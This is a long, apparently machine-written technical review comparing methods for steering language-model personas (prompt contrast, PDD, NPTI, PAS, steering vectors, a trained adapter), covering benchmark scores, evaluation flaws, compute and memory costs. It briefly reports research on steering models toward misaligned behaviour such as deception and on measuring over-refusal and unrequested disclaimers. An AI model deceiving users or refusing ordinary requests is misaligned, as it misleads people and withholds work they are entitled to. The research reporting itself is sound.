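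The neurons do transfer to new questions. Deng and colleagues identified them with questions derived from a personality questionnaire and tested them on questions from another source. The evidence for PAS is mixed. In Zhu and colleagues' own open-ended test, GPT-4o preferred PAS's replies to those of a fully fine-tuned model in 41% of cases and preferred the fine-tuned model's replies in 29%. This result fits poorly with PAS's low score in the rerun.

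An edit that is too strong can exaggerate the persona before it makes the text less fluent. Zhu and colleagues give the example of a conscientious, introverted user who asks how to prepare for a job interview. Without steering, the model suggests practising with a friend. At c = 4, it gives a nine-step plan and recommends rehearsing the answers alone first. At c = 7, the answer is still fluent, but few people would want its 12-step plan, which includes a spreadsheet of answers and a trial run of the journey.

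Further increases do reduce fluency. In NPTI, both a higher $g$ and a lower threshold for including neurons raised the trait score but made the text less fluent. When Deng and colleagues removed the weighting function $f$, trait scores barely changed but fluency dropped for most traits. The weakly related neurons, whose influence $f$ normally limits, evidently reduced fluency while adding little to the trait. A trait can also interfere with the task. Wei and colleagues report that a model with very low openness may refuse to engage with the user at all.

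### Why a full character profile is a poor fit

These methods need a contrast, and many entries in a profile don't have one. The opposite of an extravert is an introvert, but "has a brother called Tom" has no natural opposite, and few questions would bring it out. NPTI uses about 36,000 questions per trait, which takes over an hour on one graphics processor at the reported 0.11 seconds per question. That is reasonable for extraversion, which thousands of characters can share, but it is a lot of work for a detail about one character that a prompt can state in five words.

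Edits for many attributes would also conflict. If each of 20 attributes used an independently chosen 4% of the MLP neurons, they would cover nearly 60% of those neurons. Some neurons would be in the positive group for one attribute and the negative group for another, and NPTI's formula has no rule for such neurons. With the style heads, the shifts for all attributes would be applied in the same three places.

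The components also seem to control manner more than knowledge. Izawa and colleagues found that the style heads have little effect on factual content. This suits a cheerful assistant but not the six-year-old, who might sound younger after steering and still give the melting point of iron.

A more promising approach is to keep the biography and the limits of the character's knowledge in the prompt, and use an edit for one or two traits that the prompt fails to bring out. Tang and colleagues designed their vectors for this role, and got their best results on both models by combining them with a prompt. Such combinations need testing, because adding the same trait labels cut the accuracy of the mean-difference vectors on Mistral from 84.7% to 46.2%.

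## Comparing the methods on the same model and questions

Scores from different papers are a poor guide to which method is best. Deng and colleagues reported that NPTI scored 9.97 out of 10 for neuroticism on Qwen2.5-7B. This score is the sum of two ratings, one for anxious replies and one for calm ones, each out of 5, so both must be at least 4.97. When Liu and colleagues ran NPTI on the same model and benchmark to compare it with PDD, its neuroticism rating was 3.39. They may have used a different strength, prompt or version of the judge. The gap of 1.6 points is about forty times PDD's average lead over a detailed prompt on that model.

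### Conditions for a fair comparison

Every method should run on the same model, with the same questions, decoding settings and judge. *PERSONA* reports doing this for its comparison on PersonalityBench, where its steering vectors scored 9.60 and NPTI scored 9.43. But all 72 of its figures for the other methods match, to two decimals, those that Deng and colleagues had already published. A new run would almost certainly have changed a few of them, so the old results were probably copied, and part of the lead could come from differences in set-up.

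The baseline should be a prompt that a careful operator would write. ChatGPT wrote the "detailed prompt" in these comparisons, which is one paragraph long. The one for conscientiousness describes the character as organised, reliable and self-disciplined, but hardly mentions what she does in particular situations. Liu and colleagues also tested in-context examples, but didn't report how many they used or whether the description stayed in the prompt. On Qwen, the examples scored lower than a single adjective, so they may have been weak.

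The steered runs also need the same prompt. PDD strengthens a detailed prompt, while Heyman and Vandeputte ran their activation methods without a persona prompt. Liu and colleagues don't state which prompt they used with NPTI and PAS. The choice of prompt could change the ranking, because a prompt and a vector can work against each other. In *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025), explicit personality cues in the prompt consistently overrode the steering vectors.

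Strengths need tuning on questions separate from the test questions, because the best of several settings usually scores well partly by luck. Suppose ten settings are equally good and each average has an independent random error of 0.03 points. The highest of the ten will then look about 0.05 points too good, which is more than PDD's lead over the detailed prompt on Qwen. Deng and colleagues mention no separate tuning questions for NPTI. Liu and colleagues tried PDD's settings on CharacterEval, one of their test sets.

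Fidelity also has to be compared at equal coherence, as Heyman and Vandeputte did for prompts and vectors. Deng and colleagues similarly considered only the strengths at which NPTI stayed roughly as fluent as a prompted model, then chose the one with the highest trait score. Liu and colleagues set no minimum fluency for PDD.

The last condition is that the judge has been checked against people. For *PERSONA*, three experts rated 200 replies without knowing how strongly each had been steered, and their average ratings correlated at 0.91 with the judge's. These replies ranged from strong suppression of a trait to strong amplification, which makes them easy to tell apart. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026), the correlation between people and judge models was only 0.51. That study looked at the ordinary behaviour of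 different models, where the contrasts are probably smaller.

A judge can therefore be good at telling nervous replies from calm ones and still be unable to rank two nervous replies. The most useful check is to have people compare replies from the competing methods. Deng and colleagues had five people do this, and any two of them agreed on the order of a pair of replies 65% to 87% of the time. When people disagree this often, a very small difference in a judge's scores means little.

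### Why questionnaire answers can mislead

Several recent studies suggest that a model's answers about itself are a poor guide to its behaviour, so giving the steered model a personality questionnaire may not be a good substitute for judging its replies, though it would take less work. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) found that models gave stable descriptions of their own traits, but these did not consistently predict what the models did in tasks. Where traits and behaviour were linked, the link often differed from the one found in people.

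One possible explanation is that the questionnaires were written for humans. Contreras tested this by building a questionnaire about typical model behaviours, such as refusing too often or adding unrequested disclaimers. He gave its 300 items to 25 models, 30 times each, and had 151 people rate samples of the models' open-ended replies. The average correlation between the models' answers and the human ratings was 0.09, though it was 0.40 for verbosity.

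For responsiveness, the models' questionnaire answers correlated better with judge models' ratings (0.53) than with human ratings (0.18). Results from a questionnaire and a judge model can therefore support each other even when both differ from human readers' ratings.

*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) suggests that models' answers reflect general ideas about AI rather than knowledge of themselves. Answers about "capable AI agents in general" predicted a model's behaviour as well as answers about the model itself, and other models' answers about themselves predicted it even better. Naming the model in the question mainly made the answers more flattering.

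*Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026), by contrast, found that a fine-grained questionnaire predicted behaviour in the same session about as well as people's intentions predict their actions. A Big Five questionnaire did roughly ten times worse under the same conditions. When the questionnaire and the task took place in separate sessions, the link disappeared for sycophancy but remained for honesty.

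These studies mostly concern how models describe themselves, but the same problem can affect steering. PAS, for example, reproduced people's questionnaire answers well but had little effect on open-ended replies in Deng and colleagues' test. A questionnaire can show that an intervention has an effect, but methods should be ranked on the kind of text the operator wants.

### Three benchmarks

In the CharacterEval benchmark, the model reads a character's profile and part of a dialogue, then writes the character's next line. *CPO* (2025), a paper on training role-playing models, lists twelve measures for the benchmark in three groups: conversational ability, character consistency and attractiveness. CharacterRM, the benchmark's scoring model, was trained to imitate human ratings. According to the survey *Role-Playing Agents Driven by Large Language Models* (2026), CharacterRM's scores match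 human judgments better than GPT-4's do.

Liu and colleagues report only the five measures of character consistency. Two rate the character's actions and way of speaking. The other three rate whether the reply reveals any of the character's knowledge, whether that knowledge is accurate, and whether the character avoids knowing things she shouldn't. The last measure would apply to the six-year-old who knows the melting point of iron. The paper leaves out the scores for the conversational measures, which include fluency and coherence, so the published results don't show whether PDD damaged either.

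Beyond Dialogue is a similar test with 280 Chinese and 31 English characters in 3,552 dialogues, each set in a particular scene. For this benchmark, Liu and colleagues report only which of two replies GPT-4o preferred.

PersonalityBench tests one trait at a time, with about 450 questions in total, or 90 per trait. These are separate from the 180,000 questions that NPTI uses to find neurons. ChatGPT wrote the test questions from a dataset of everyday social situations. Each presents a dilemma that people with opposite personalities should resolve differently. "What do you usually do at the weekend?" would not work, because an introvert and an extravert might both answer that they see friends. Deng and colleagues had five students check a sample, and for every trait a majority considered at least 90% of the questions suitable.

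### PDD with full characters

On the two character benchmarks, GPT-4o compared PDD's replies with those of four other methods. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that PDD won and lost. The rest must be ties, which the paper doesn't list.

| Benchmark and other method | Qwen2.5-7B: won | Lost | Tied | Llama-3-8B: won | Lost | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CharacterEval, single adjective | 51.2 | 34.7 | 14.1 | 52.5 | 43.1 | 4.4 |
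| CharacterEval, detailed prompt | 48.7 | 38.5 | 12.8 | 39.1 | 31.3 | 29.6 |
| CharacterEval, examples | 65.3 | 33.1 | 1.6 | 63.1 | 35.7 | 1.2 |
| CharacterEval, OPAD | 52.8 | 41.5 | 5.7 | 48.2 | 41.6 | 10.2 |
| Beyond Dialogue, single adjective | 63.9 | 30.2 | 5.9 | 56.2 | 41.9 | 1.9 |
| Beyond Dialogue, detailed prompt | 43.0 | 37.6 | 19.4 | 46.8 | 36.5 | 16.7 |
| Beyond Dialogue, examples | 60.9 | 35.4 | 3.7 | 64.2 | 35.0 | 0.8 |
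| Beyond Dialogue, OPAD | 49.0 | 43.5 | 7.5 | 47.6 | 36.8 | 15.6 |

PDD won more often than it lost in all sixteen comparisons. The comparison with the detailed prompt matters most to an operator, because that's what she would use if she didn't have PDD. Counting a tie as half a win, PDD scored between 53% and 55% against it. The lead is probably real if GPT-4o judged whole datasets, since a ten-point difference over 1,785 dialogues is more than four standard errors. But the operator would notice little improvement in any single conversation.

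CharacterRM also put PDD first, and Liu and colleagues ran this test on two more sizes of Qwen:

| Model | Single adjective | Detailed prompt | Examples | OPAD | PDD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 2.68 | 2.67 | 2.44 | 2.70 | 2.85 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.75 | 2.83 | 2.55 | 2.61 | 2.85 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 2.94 | 2.83 | 2.64 | 2.95 | 3.26 |
| Llama-3-8B | 2.61 | 2.62 | 2.75 | 2.59 | 2.81 |

PDD's lead over the detailed prompt was 0.19 at 3 billion parameters, 0.02 at 7 billion and 0.42 at 14 billion. These figures show no steady trend, although Liu and colleagues write that PDD's gains grow with model size. The 14-billion result is the best evidence for PDD on this benchmark, but the detailed prompt scored lower there than a single-adjective prompt. PDD led OPAD, the next best method, by 0.30.

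More than half of the 0.42-point gain at 14 billion parameters comes from one measure, knowledge exposure, which rose from 1.39 to 2.59. Replies score higher on this measure when they reveal something the character knows. The ratings for speaking style and actions also rose, by 0.51 and 0.30 points. Some of these gains may come from length, because a longer reply has more room for both knowledge and style, and PDD's reply is the longest in all four character dialogues printed in the paper. GPT-4o's instructions told it to ignore length. Reporting the average reply length for each method would help to show whether it did.

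The two judges also rank the other methods differently. On Llama, CharacterRM rated examples above the detailed prompt, at 2.75 against 2.62. GPT-4o preferred PDD to examples in 63% of cases and to the detailed prompt in 39%, which suggests that examples are weaker than the detailed prompt. At least one of the judges must be measuring something other than overall quality.

CharacterRM scores differ little between models. With a detailed prompt, GPT-4o scored 2.87 as a role-player, 0.04 above Qwen2.5-7B with the same kind of prompt. DeepSeek-R1 scored 2.43. A small model with PDD can therefore match GPT-4o on this test without role-playing as well.

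### PDD with single traits

PersonalityBench is the only one of the three benchmarks on which Liu and colleagues also tested PAS and NPTI. These are the averages over the five traits, on a scale from 1 to 5:

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| PDD | 4.57 | 4.57 |
| Detailed prompt | 4.53 | 4.47 |
| PAS | 4.49 | 4.34 |
| NPTI | 4.48 | 4.53 |
| OPAD | 4.34 | 4.25 |
| Single adjective | 4.31 | 4.01 |
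| Examples | 4.22 | 4.09 |

According to the paper, PDD consistently outperforms every other method across the five traits. The detailed results contradict this:

| Trait | Qwen: PDD | Qwen: best other method | Llama: PDD | Llama: best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 4.92 | 4.90 (detailed prompt) | 4.84 | 4.82 (detailed prompt) |
| Conscientiousness | 4.97 | 4.98 (detailed prompt) | 4.82 | 4.72 (OPAD) |
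| Extraversion | 4.66 | 4.71 (NPTI) | 4.30 | 4.38 (NPTI) |
| Neuroticism | 3.54 | 3.79 (OPAD) | 4.13 | 4.82 (NPTI) |
| Openness | 4.75 | 4.83 (NPTI) | 4.78 | 4.68 (NPTI) |

PDD leads in four of the ten cases. Its worst result is neuroticism on Llama, where it scores 4.13, compared with 4.19 for the detailed prompt and 4.82 for NPTI. PDD has the best average because it never scores very low relative to the other methods, whereas NPTI scores only 4.16 for conscientiousness on Llama.

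For some traits, scores are already so high that there is very little room for improvement. On Qwen, the detailed prompt scores 4.90 out of 5 for agreeableness, so no method could beat it by more than 0.1. The variance is 0.09, which fits whole-number ratings where nine replies in ten get a 5 and the rest get a 4. In *PERSONA*'s tests, the model scored 90.8 out of 100 for compassion without any steering.

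Liu and colleagues give only one score per trait, and in all their examples the model is asked for the high end of a trait. If they left out the low ends, their test favours methods that do very little. This would explain why PAS does fairly well here, averaging 4.34 on Llama, but scores only 6.93 out of 10 in Deng and colleagues' test, where models also had to give introverted, careless and disagreeable replies. Neuroticism is the only trait in Liu and colleagues' table that clearly goes against the assistant default, and PDD doesn't lead on it with either model.

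PDD's ratings vary less from question to question than those of the other methods. The average variance is 0.22 on Qwen and 0.29 on Llama, compared with 0.48 and 0.49 for the detailed prompt. Some of this is because ratings that are nearly all 5, the maximum, can't vary much. But PDD and the detailed prompt have similar average ratings, so PDD probably produces fewer replies that miss the trait. For an operator who needs every reply to stay in character, this may matter more than a slightly higher average.

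Given the variances and 90 questions per trait, the difference between PDD and the detailed prompt on Qwen has a standard error of about 0.04, which is as large as the difference itself. The same is true of PDD and NPTI on Llama. These estimates treat each pair of methods' ratings as independent, and comparing them question by question could be more precise. Liu and colleagues report a p-value below 0.05 but don't say which methods it compares.

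### Giving a friend the last dollar

In one PersonalityBench question, the character needs her last dollar for the bus home, but her friend Remy could really use it. The question asks what she would do. Her persona is agreeable and puts other people's needs before her own.

With the detailed prompt, the model says it values harmony, then buys the bus ticket. With the single adjective, the examples, PAS and NPTI, it also puts the journey home first, usually offering to help Remy another way. With OPAD, it leans towards giving Remy the dollar, then looks for a solution that would suit both of them. PDD is the only method that makes the model clearly give the dollar away, and the reply includes suggestions to walk home or ask someone for a lift.

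Liu and colleagues consider PDD's reply the best match for the persona because the choice is selfless. They are right if only the decision is judged, but the reply sounds like an assistant analysing a case. The speaker weighs whether the gift would create gratitude or resentment, and ends by explaining that the decision fits their own values. In NPTI's reply, the speaker opens with "Ugh, that's such a tough spot!" and worries about Remy as a real friend would, but keeps the money.

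The judge is told to rate how strongly a reply reflects the trait, so a more extreme choice can score higher than a more natural one. For example, many agreeable people would buy the ticket. An operator writing a novel might prefer NPTI's reply, while a researcher simulating economic decisions would care mostly about how the dollar is used. Rating the decision and the voice separately would serve both users.

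### The human evaluation of PDD

Liu and colleagues also asked five people to choose the reply that best matched the persona, using 100 samples from the character benchmarks and 100 from the trait benchmark. They present the results as further support for PDD, but give the win rates only in charts. The paper does not report how often the five agreed with one another or with GPT-4o.

The evaluators were researchers who work on role-playing models and preference alignment. They may notice details that ordinary users miss, but may also share the authors' idea of what a persona should look like. The paper doesn't report whether the evaluators knew which method had produced each reply.

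With 100 samples, a share near 50% has a margin of error of about ten percentage points. The evaluation could therefore confirm a large advantage, such as the one over examples, but not the small one over a detailed prompt. Having five people rate each sample makes each verdict more reliable, but the samples still cover only 100 situations.

### Fifty behaviours, prompted and steered

The comparisons so far involve only full characters and Big Five traits. In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) tested 50 behaviours of five kinds, with 1,000 questions for each. They built mean-difference vectors for Llama 3.1 8B and added them at layer 15. Each prompt was "You are [persona description]" followed by the question. The table gives average trait scores out of 100.

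| Kind of behaviour | Steering vector | Prompt on Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviour, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Archetypes, such as a pirate or a vegan advocate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Results for the fifth kind, style and format, varied widely. Steering worked well for double spacing but often did worse than a prompt for writing in capital letters.

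Bas and Novak conclude that vectors can change a model's disposition but can't supply knowledge. A plausible reason is that the vectors are made by averaging activations across replies. An anxious character sounds anxious in every reply, so the average keeps that tone. Only a few replies depend on the fact that Curie discovered radium, so averaging mostly removes it. Putting her name in a prompt lets the model retrieve whichever fact the current question needs. A vector for childishness may fail for the six-year-old for the same reason, even though that role requires less knowledge rather than more.

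The figures in the first two rows don't show that steering is better than prompting for traits. Averaged over all trials, steered replies scored 49.3 for coherence and 44.0 for relevance to the question, while prompted ones scored about 88 and around 80. The trials covered strengths from 1 to 20, many of them far too high, so the replies behind the 90.8 may have been better than this average, but the paper doesn't give their coherence separately. The prompts were also very short, and longer ones could raise the figures in the second column. The vectors used a single layer for every behaviour, so a better layer could raise those in the first.

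The paper only partly compares the methods on the same model. According to the methods section, Llama 3.1 8B was both steered and prompted, as a fair test requires, but one chart labels the prompted model as LLaMA-2-70b. The other prompted model, called GPT-4 in one place and GPT-4.1 in another, was never steered, so differences between it and the steered Llama could come from the models themselves. The same problem affects the most striking claim, that steering raised hallucination scores by more than 60 points over prompting, because the text doesn't specify which prompted model it refers to. The paper also lists fine-tuning as a third method but reports no results for it.

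In the study, the distance between a vector's positive and negative examples had almost no correlation with trait scores across the 50 behaviours (−0.05), so it is little help in choosing a vector. Adding more examples was more useful. For the vegan persona, vectors built from larger sets could be used at higher strengths before the text broke down.

### Pairs that still need a direct test

The most important missing comparison is between decoding-time steering and steering vectors. Liu and colleagues compared PDD with methods that edit attention heads and neurons, but not with a vector in the residual stream. Deng and colleagues, *PERSONA*, Heyman and Vandeputte, and Bas and Novak all tested such vectors, but not alongside a decoding-time method. So none of these studies can show whether PDD or prompt contrast gives a stronger persona than a vector when the text is equally coherent.

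OPAD is a form of prompt contrast, so it provides some indirect evidence. It scored below NPTI on both models, but it ran at only one strength, and a different second prompt might have helped. Liu and colleagues didn't test contrast with a default assistant prompt, which made Qwen models act as weak students, or the version that deletes a villain's immoral goals from the second prompt. PDD's advantage over simpler forms of contrast is therefore uncertain, especially for personas that oppose the assistant default.

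Among the activation methods, PDD also has no direct comparison with the three style heads, IRIS or PersonaDose.

An experiment on a single model could settle the most important of these questions. Every condition would use the same detailed prompt, either alone or with prompt contrast, PDD or a steering vector added. The personas should include some that conflict with the model's default assistant persona, such as an anxious person, a villain and a child. The researchers would tune each method on practice questions, then compare trait scores at settings where the output is as coherent as with the prompt alone. They would also need more questions than the 90 per trait in PersonalityBench. If ratings have a variance of 0.5 and the methods' errors are independent, reliably detecting a difference of 0.1 points takes about 800 questions per trait.

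## Counting the compute, setup and access each method needs

PDD's small lead over a detailed prompt would be worth having if it took almost no extra compute, but probably not if every reply took twenty times as much. Comparing the methods means counting the work before the first reply, the work for each reply, and the access to the model that each method requires. A steering vector takes thousands of sampled replies to prepare but then adds almost no compute, while prompt contrast needs little preparation but adds more compute for every token.

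### One reply from a 7-billion-parameter model

Compute is usually counted in floating-point operations (FLOPs), which are single additions or multiplications. *Agentic Chain-of-Thought Steering for Efficient and Controllable LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives the standard estimate for generating text:

$$\text{FLOPs} \approx 2 \times \text{parameters} \times \text{tokens}$$

The same estimate works for reading a prompt, so a model with 7 billion parameters needs about 14 billion FLOPs for each token it reads or generates. The estimate leaves out the work of comparing each token with earlier ones, which adds only about 2% at the lengths used here.

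Suppose the persona is a 500-token profile with 20 attributes, and the reply has 200 tokens. The user's message and the default system prompt are short enough to ignore. The software can also keep the profile's attention keys and values in a key-value cache, so that later requests don't have to process the profile again.

| Method | Tokens, new profile | Trillion FLOPs | Tokens, cached profile | Trillion FLOPs |
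|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profile in the prompt | 700 | 9.8 | 200 | 2.8 |
| Profile and 400 tokens of examples | 1,100 | 15.4 | 200 | 2.8 |
| Contrast with a default prompt | 900 | 12.6 | 400 | 5.6 |
| Contrast with an edited profile | 1,400 | 19.6 | 400 | 5.6 |
| PDD, two attributes kept | 14,800 | 207 | 4,800 | 67 |
| Steering vector, no profile | 200 | 2.8 | 200 | 2.8 |
| Steering vector and profile | 700 | 9.8 | 200 | 2.8 |

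Prompt contrast doubles the compute for the reply, but with a new profile and a one-line second prompt, total compute rises by only 29%.

Most of PDD's compute goes to scoring the attributes. Writing the draft takes 700 tokens. The model then reads the 200-token draft after each of 20 shortened profiles of 475 tokens, which takes 13,500 tokens. The final reply takes 600 because three contexts run side by side. Caching all the shortened profiles removes much of this work, but PDD still uses 24 times as much compute as a cached prompt.

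Two changes can reduce the compute the method needs. A shortened profile is identical to the full one up to the missing attribute, so the software can reuse that part of the cache and cut the scoring to about 8,750 tokens. Merging the 20 attributes into five larger ones would reduce the total for a new profile from 14,800 tokens to 4,300. However, the pseudocode that Liu and colleagues published loops over every attribute at every token, so anyone who follows it literally will run 21 contexts instead of three.

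### Why twice the compute can take less than twice the time

To produce one token, a graphics processor has to read all the model's weights from its memory, about 14 gigabytes for this model at two bytes per weight. When it serves a single user, it spends most of its time reading weights and has spare computing capacity. Two contexts processed as a batch share one reading of the weights, so the second adds little delay. When it serves hundreds of users, the processor is already busy calculating, and the extra contexts take computing time from other users' replies.

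*DIAL* measured this for prompt contrast on Gemma-2-9B, using an Nvidia H200 processor and vLLM, an open-source program for serving language models. The figures are relative to the same model without contrast.

| Replies generated at once | Time per token | Total tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.15 | 0.86 |
| 32 | 1.45 | 0.66 |
| 128 | 2.06 | 0.47 |
| 256 | 2.40 | 0.41 |

A hobbyist with one conversation would hardly notice the 15% delay. A company with a busy server would need more than twice the hardware.

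Liu and colleagues appear to report no latency or throughput for PDD, although they mention that each extra attribute adds overhead. Batching can let PDD's three contexts share the weights in the same way, but the user still sees nothing until the model has written a whole draft reply and scored the attributes. Scoring is fast for the number of tokens involved because the model reads many at once. On a processor that sustains 200 trillion FLOPs per second, the 13,500 tokens would take about a second. PDD should therefore take at least twice as long as a prompt to finish a reply, and far longer to show the first word.

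Adding a fixed vector causes no measurable delay. In *Beyond Steering Vector* (2026), Gemma-2-9B took 57.2 milliseconds per token without steering and 57.0 with a mean-difference vector. The paper's own method, FLAS, recalculates the edit for every token and took 79.5 milliseconds, or 1.39 times as long. PersonaDose uses the same architecture, so its delay is probably similar. The delay also depends on the software. *DIAL* measured FLAS in vLLM at 1.12 to 1.19 times the normal time.

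A vector can also save time by replacing text. *Neural Procedural Memory* (2026) gave an agent its past experience either as text or as a steering vector. The text raised prompt-reading time from 63 to 280 milliseconds, while the vector raised it to 71. But building the vector and choosing its strength took another 208 milliseconds, which used up almost all of the saving. A persona vector is built once by the operator, so it avoids this delay on each request. Caching a text profile also avoids most of the reading time, so the vector's speed advantage is largest for personas that change with every request.

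### Memory for the extra contexts

Each context needs its own key-value cache. According to *Latent Undertow* (2026), 30 tokens take up 3.75 megabytes in Llama-3.1-8B, or 0.125 megabytes per token. At that rate, the profile and reply in the example would need about 88 megabytes. Contrast with a default prompt adds 25 megabytes for the second copy of the reply, while contrast with an edited profile adds 88. PDD's three contexts need about 256 megabytes while it writes the final reply.

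For one user, the cache is tiny next to the 16 gigabytes of weights. For 256 users with different characters, the caches would take 22 gigabytes with an ordinary prompt and 66 with PDD. In *DIAL*'s tests, prompt contrast ran out of memory at 256 simultaneous replies when run with Hugging Face's software instead of vLLM. If all the users talk to the same character, the server can store the profile once, and only the replies need separate space. Keeping all 20 shortened profiles for PDD would take about 1.2 gigabytes per character.

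The figures also depend on the model's design. Llama-3.1-8B stores eight sets of keys and values per layer, and a model of the same shape with 32 sets would need four times the memory to store them.

### Preparing a vector or an adapter

The Persona Vectors pipeline needs 2,000 judged replies for one trait. At 200 tokens each, generating them takes 400,000 tokens, or 5.6 quadrillion FLOPs. Prompt contrast uses the same amount of compute to process its second context over 2,000 replies. Counting the judge's compute as well, a vector therefore uses less compute overall than contrast only after a few thousand replies. Contrast takes less compute for a character who appears in one scene of a game, but for a support assistant that answers a million messages, the compute needed to build the vector is negligible.

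Finding the right strength can take more work than building the vector. To map how trait scores change with strength, Jin and colleagues tested 13 settings on 20 questions, with ten replies to each question at each setting. This required 2,600 replies and 5,200 judgements per trait, two for each reply. Contrast also needs tuning, and each test reply takes more compute, so the work of tuning a vector is no reason to choose contrast instead.

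Prompts also need setup that is easy to overlook. *Beyond Steering Vector* points out that GPT-4o-mini wrote the strong prompts in *AxBench*, a separate one for each concept. That takes one call to a commercial model per concept, which is still far less work than judging thousands of replies.

*DIAL* trains a small adapter in advance to imitate prompt contrast at different strengths by editing the activations at one layer. The model then needs only one context during decoding, and in vLLM it keeps 96% to 99% of its normal throughput. Training took about four hours on one H200 processor and required only instructions and user requests, with no judged replies. The same adapter then accepts new personas as text.

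How well the imitation works depends on the model. On seven personas not in the training data, the adapter alone, at a setting equivalent to α = 1, scored 90.9 out of 100 on Gemma-2-9B, close to the prompt's 92.6. On Llama-3.1-8B it scored 53.6, compared with 91.9 for the prompt. It was more useful when added to the prompt on Qwen2.5-7B, where a moderate setting raised the score from 76.9 to 84.9.

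### Spending the same compute on a larger model

An operator with enough compute to run two contexts per token for guidance could instead run one context on a model twice the size. Sanchez and colleagues compared these options on nine standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. They found no significant difference on five tests, while guidance did better on two and the larger model did better on two. But they used 2023 models without personas, and the lack of a significant difference doesn't prove that the options are equally good.

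Dong and colleagues' published results allow a more relevant comparison between Qwen-2.5-7B with contrast and Qwen-2.5-14B without it, which need about the same compute per generated token.

| Test | 7B, contrast at α = 1 | 14B, no contrast |
|---|---|---|
| Format rules followed | 65.0% | 66.9% |
| Prompt-Steering index, one statement | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Prompt-Steering index, five statements | 0.90 | 0.92 |
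| Problems solved as a weak student (lower is better) | 46.5% | 91.0% |
| Problems solved as a strong student | 89.5% | 92.5% |
| Distance from the target reading grade | 2.2 | 3.4 |
| On-topic questions accepted by a specialist | 36.5% | 88.8% |

The larger model is slightly better at ordinary instructions and much better at answering legitimate questions as a specialist. Contrast is much better for the weak student and the young writers, personas that both go against the model's default behavior as an assistant. A larger model can make these personas worse: without contrast, Qwen-2.5-32B was a less convincing weak student than the 14-billion-parameter model. The larger model also needs twice the memory for its weights, so an operator with a small graphics processor may be unable to run it.

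PDD does badly in this comparison. The 207 trillion FLOPs it needs with a new profile would be enough to run an ordinary prompt on a model with almost 150 billion parameters. On CharacterEval, Qwen2.5-14B scored 2.94 with a single adjective, while the 7-billion-parameter model scored 2.85 with PDD. These CharacterRM scores are too close to prove that the 14-billion-parameter model plays characters better, but they don't suggest that PDD is an efficient substitute for a larger model.

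### Choosing the best of several replies

The same compute could also pay for more attempts with an ordinary prompt. The 900 tokens that contrast needs with a new profile would cover one reading of the profile and two replies. If each reply has an independent 15% chance of being in character, the chance that at least one of $n$ is in character is

$$1-(1-0.15)^n$$

With two replies, the chance of getting a right one is only 28%, so contrast has a good chance of doing better. PDD's 14,800 tokens would be enough to generate 71 replies, or about 35 if the same model also reads each one to judge it. With 35 replies, the chance is above 99% if the judge recognises the right one.

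Extra attempts help only if the model sometimes produces the persona, whereas contrast can raise the probability of a token that sampling almost never picks. None of the persona studies discussed so far compares the two approaches directly. Programming tests, where a program can check each attempt, offer a rough guide. In Sanchez and colleagues' tests, a small code model solved 11.0% of the problems with one attempt and 17.0% with ten. The best guidance strength raised the single-attempt figure only to 11.8%. More attempts can therefore be a good use of compute when success is easy to check.

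### What the interface has to provide

Describing the persona, giving examples and choosing among several replies work with any service that accepts a prompt and returns text. Prompt contrast needs the next-token scores under both prompts, and some commercial interfaces return only some of these scores. Jin and colleagues, for example, used the log-probabilities of the 20 most likely tokens from GPT-4.1-mini, their judge model.

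An operator could build a slow form of prompt contrast from such lists by requesting one token at a time under each prompt, provided the interface lets the model continue a reply the operator has started. The short lists are less of a problem because the plausibility threshold removes unlikely tokens anyway. If a token is missing from the default prompt's list, its probability there is at most that of the twentieth token, so the operator can calculate a minimum for how much the persona favours it.

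This is impractical for conversation. A 200-token reply would take 400 requests and send about 140,000 input tokens, mostly repetitions of the profile. If each pair of requests took a third of a second, the user would wait over a minute.

A token bias, which adds a fixed number to a token's logit, is no replacement. A bias that makes "Um" more likely at the start of the child's reply also makes it more likely in the middle of every sentence. PDD also needs a feature that returns the log-probability of text the operator supplies, which it uses to score its draft under each profile. Models from the same provider can differ in these features, so the operator should check the documentation for the exact model before choosing a method.

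With open-weight models, the operator can read the logits directly and insert a hook, a piece of code that changes the activations as they leave a layer. *DIAL* ran prompt contrast, FLAS and its own adapter in both vLLM and Hugging Face's software, so both can support this work. The operator may have to write the code herself, because published code is not always available. *DIAL* left PersonaDose out of its comparison in October 2026 because PersonaDose's code and trained networks had not been released.

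The table brings the costs together, with compute relative to a prompt whose profile is already in the cache.

| Method | Before the first reply | Compute per reply | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description | Writing and testing | 1× | Text |
| Examples | Writing or collecting, testing | 1× once cached | Text |
| Best of $n$ replies | A judge or checking program | $n$×, plus judging | Text |
| Prompt contrast | A second prompt, tuning α | 2× | Logits at every step |
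| PDD | Dividing the profile into attributes, tuning β | 24× with 20 attributes | Logits, and probabilities of a supplied text |
| Steering vector | 2,000 judged replies per trait, tuning c | About 1× | Weights and a hook |
| NPTI | About 36,000 questions per trait, tuning | About 1× | Weights and a hook |
| PersonaDose | 1,250 training examples, then 2,600 judged replies per trait | Slightly above 1× | Weights and a hook |
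| Adapter from *DIAL* | About four hours of training per model | About 1× | Weights and a hook |

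## Checking fluency, ability and stability in long conversations

Once a persona is strong enough, the operator needs to check what else the steering has changed. Suppose she asks the six-year-old persona what cows eat. These invented replies show six ways the answer can go wrong.

| Failure | Reply | What catches it |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | "Grass and grass and grass and grass and grass." | Repetition rate |
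| Broken grammar | "Cow the is eats um green of." | Coherence score, perplexity |
| Caricature | "Moo moo! Teddy loves moo-moos! Wheee!" | Readers who know how children talk |
| Wrong fact | "They eat mice." | Questions the persona should get right |
| Refusal | "I'm not allowed to talk about cows." | Harmless everyday requests |
| Return to the default | "Cows are ruminants that mainly eat grass, hay and silage." | Trait score late in a conversation |

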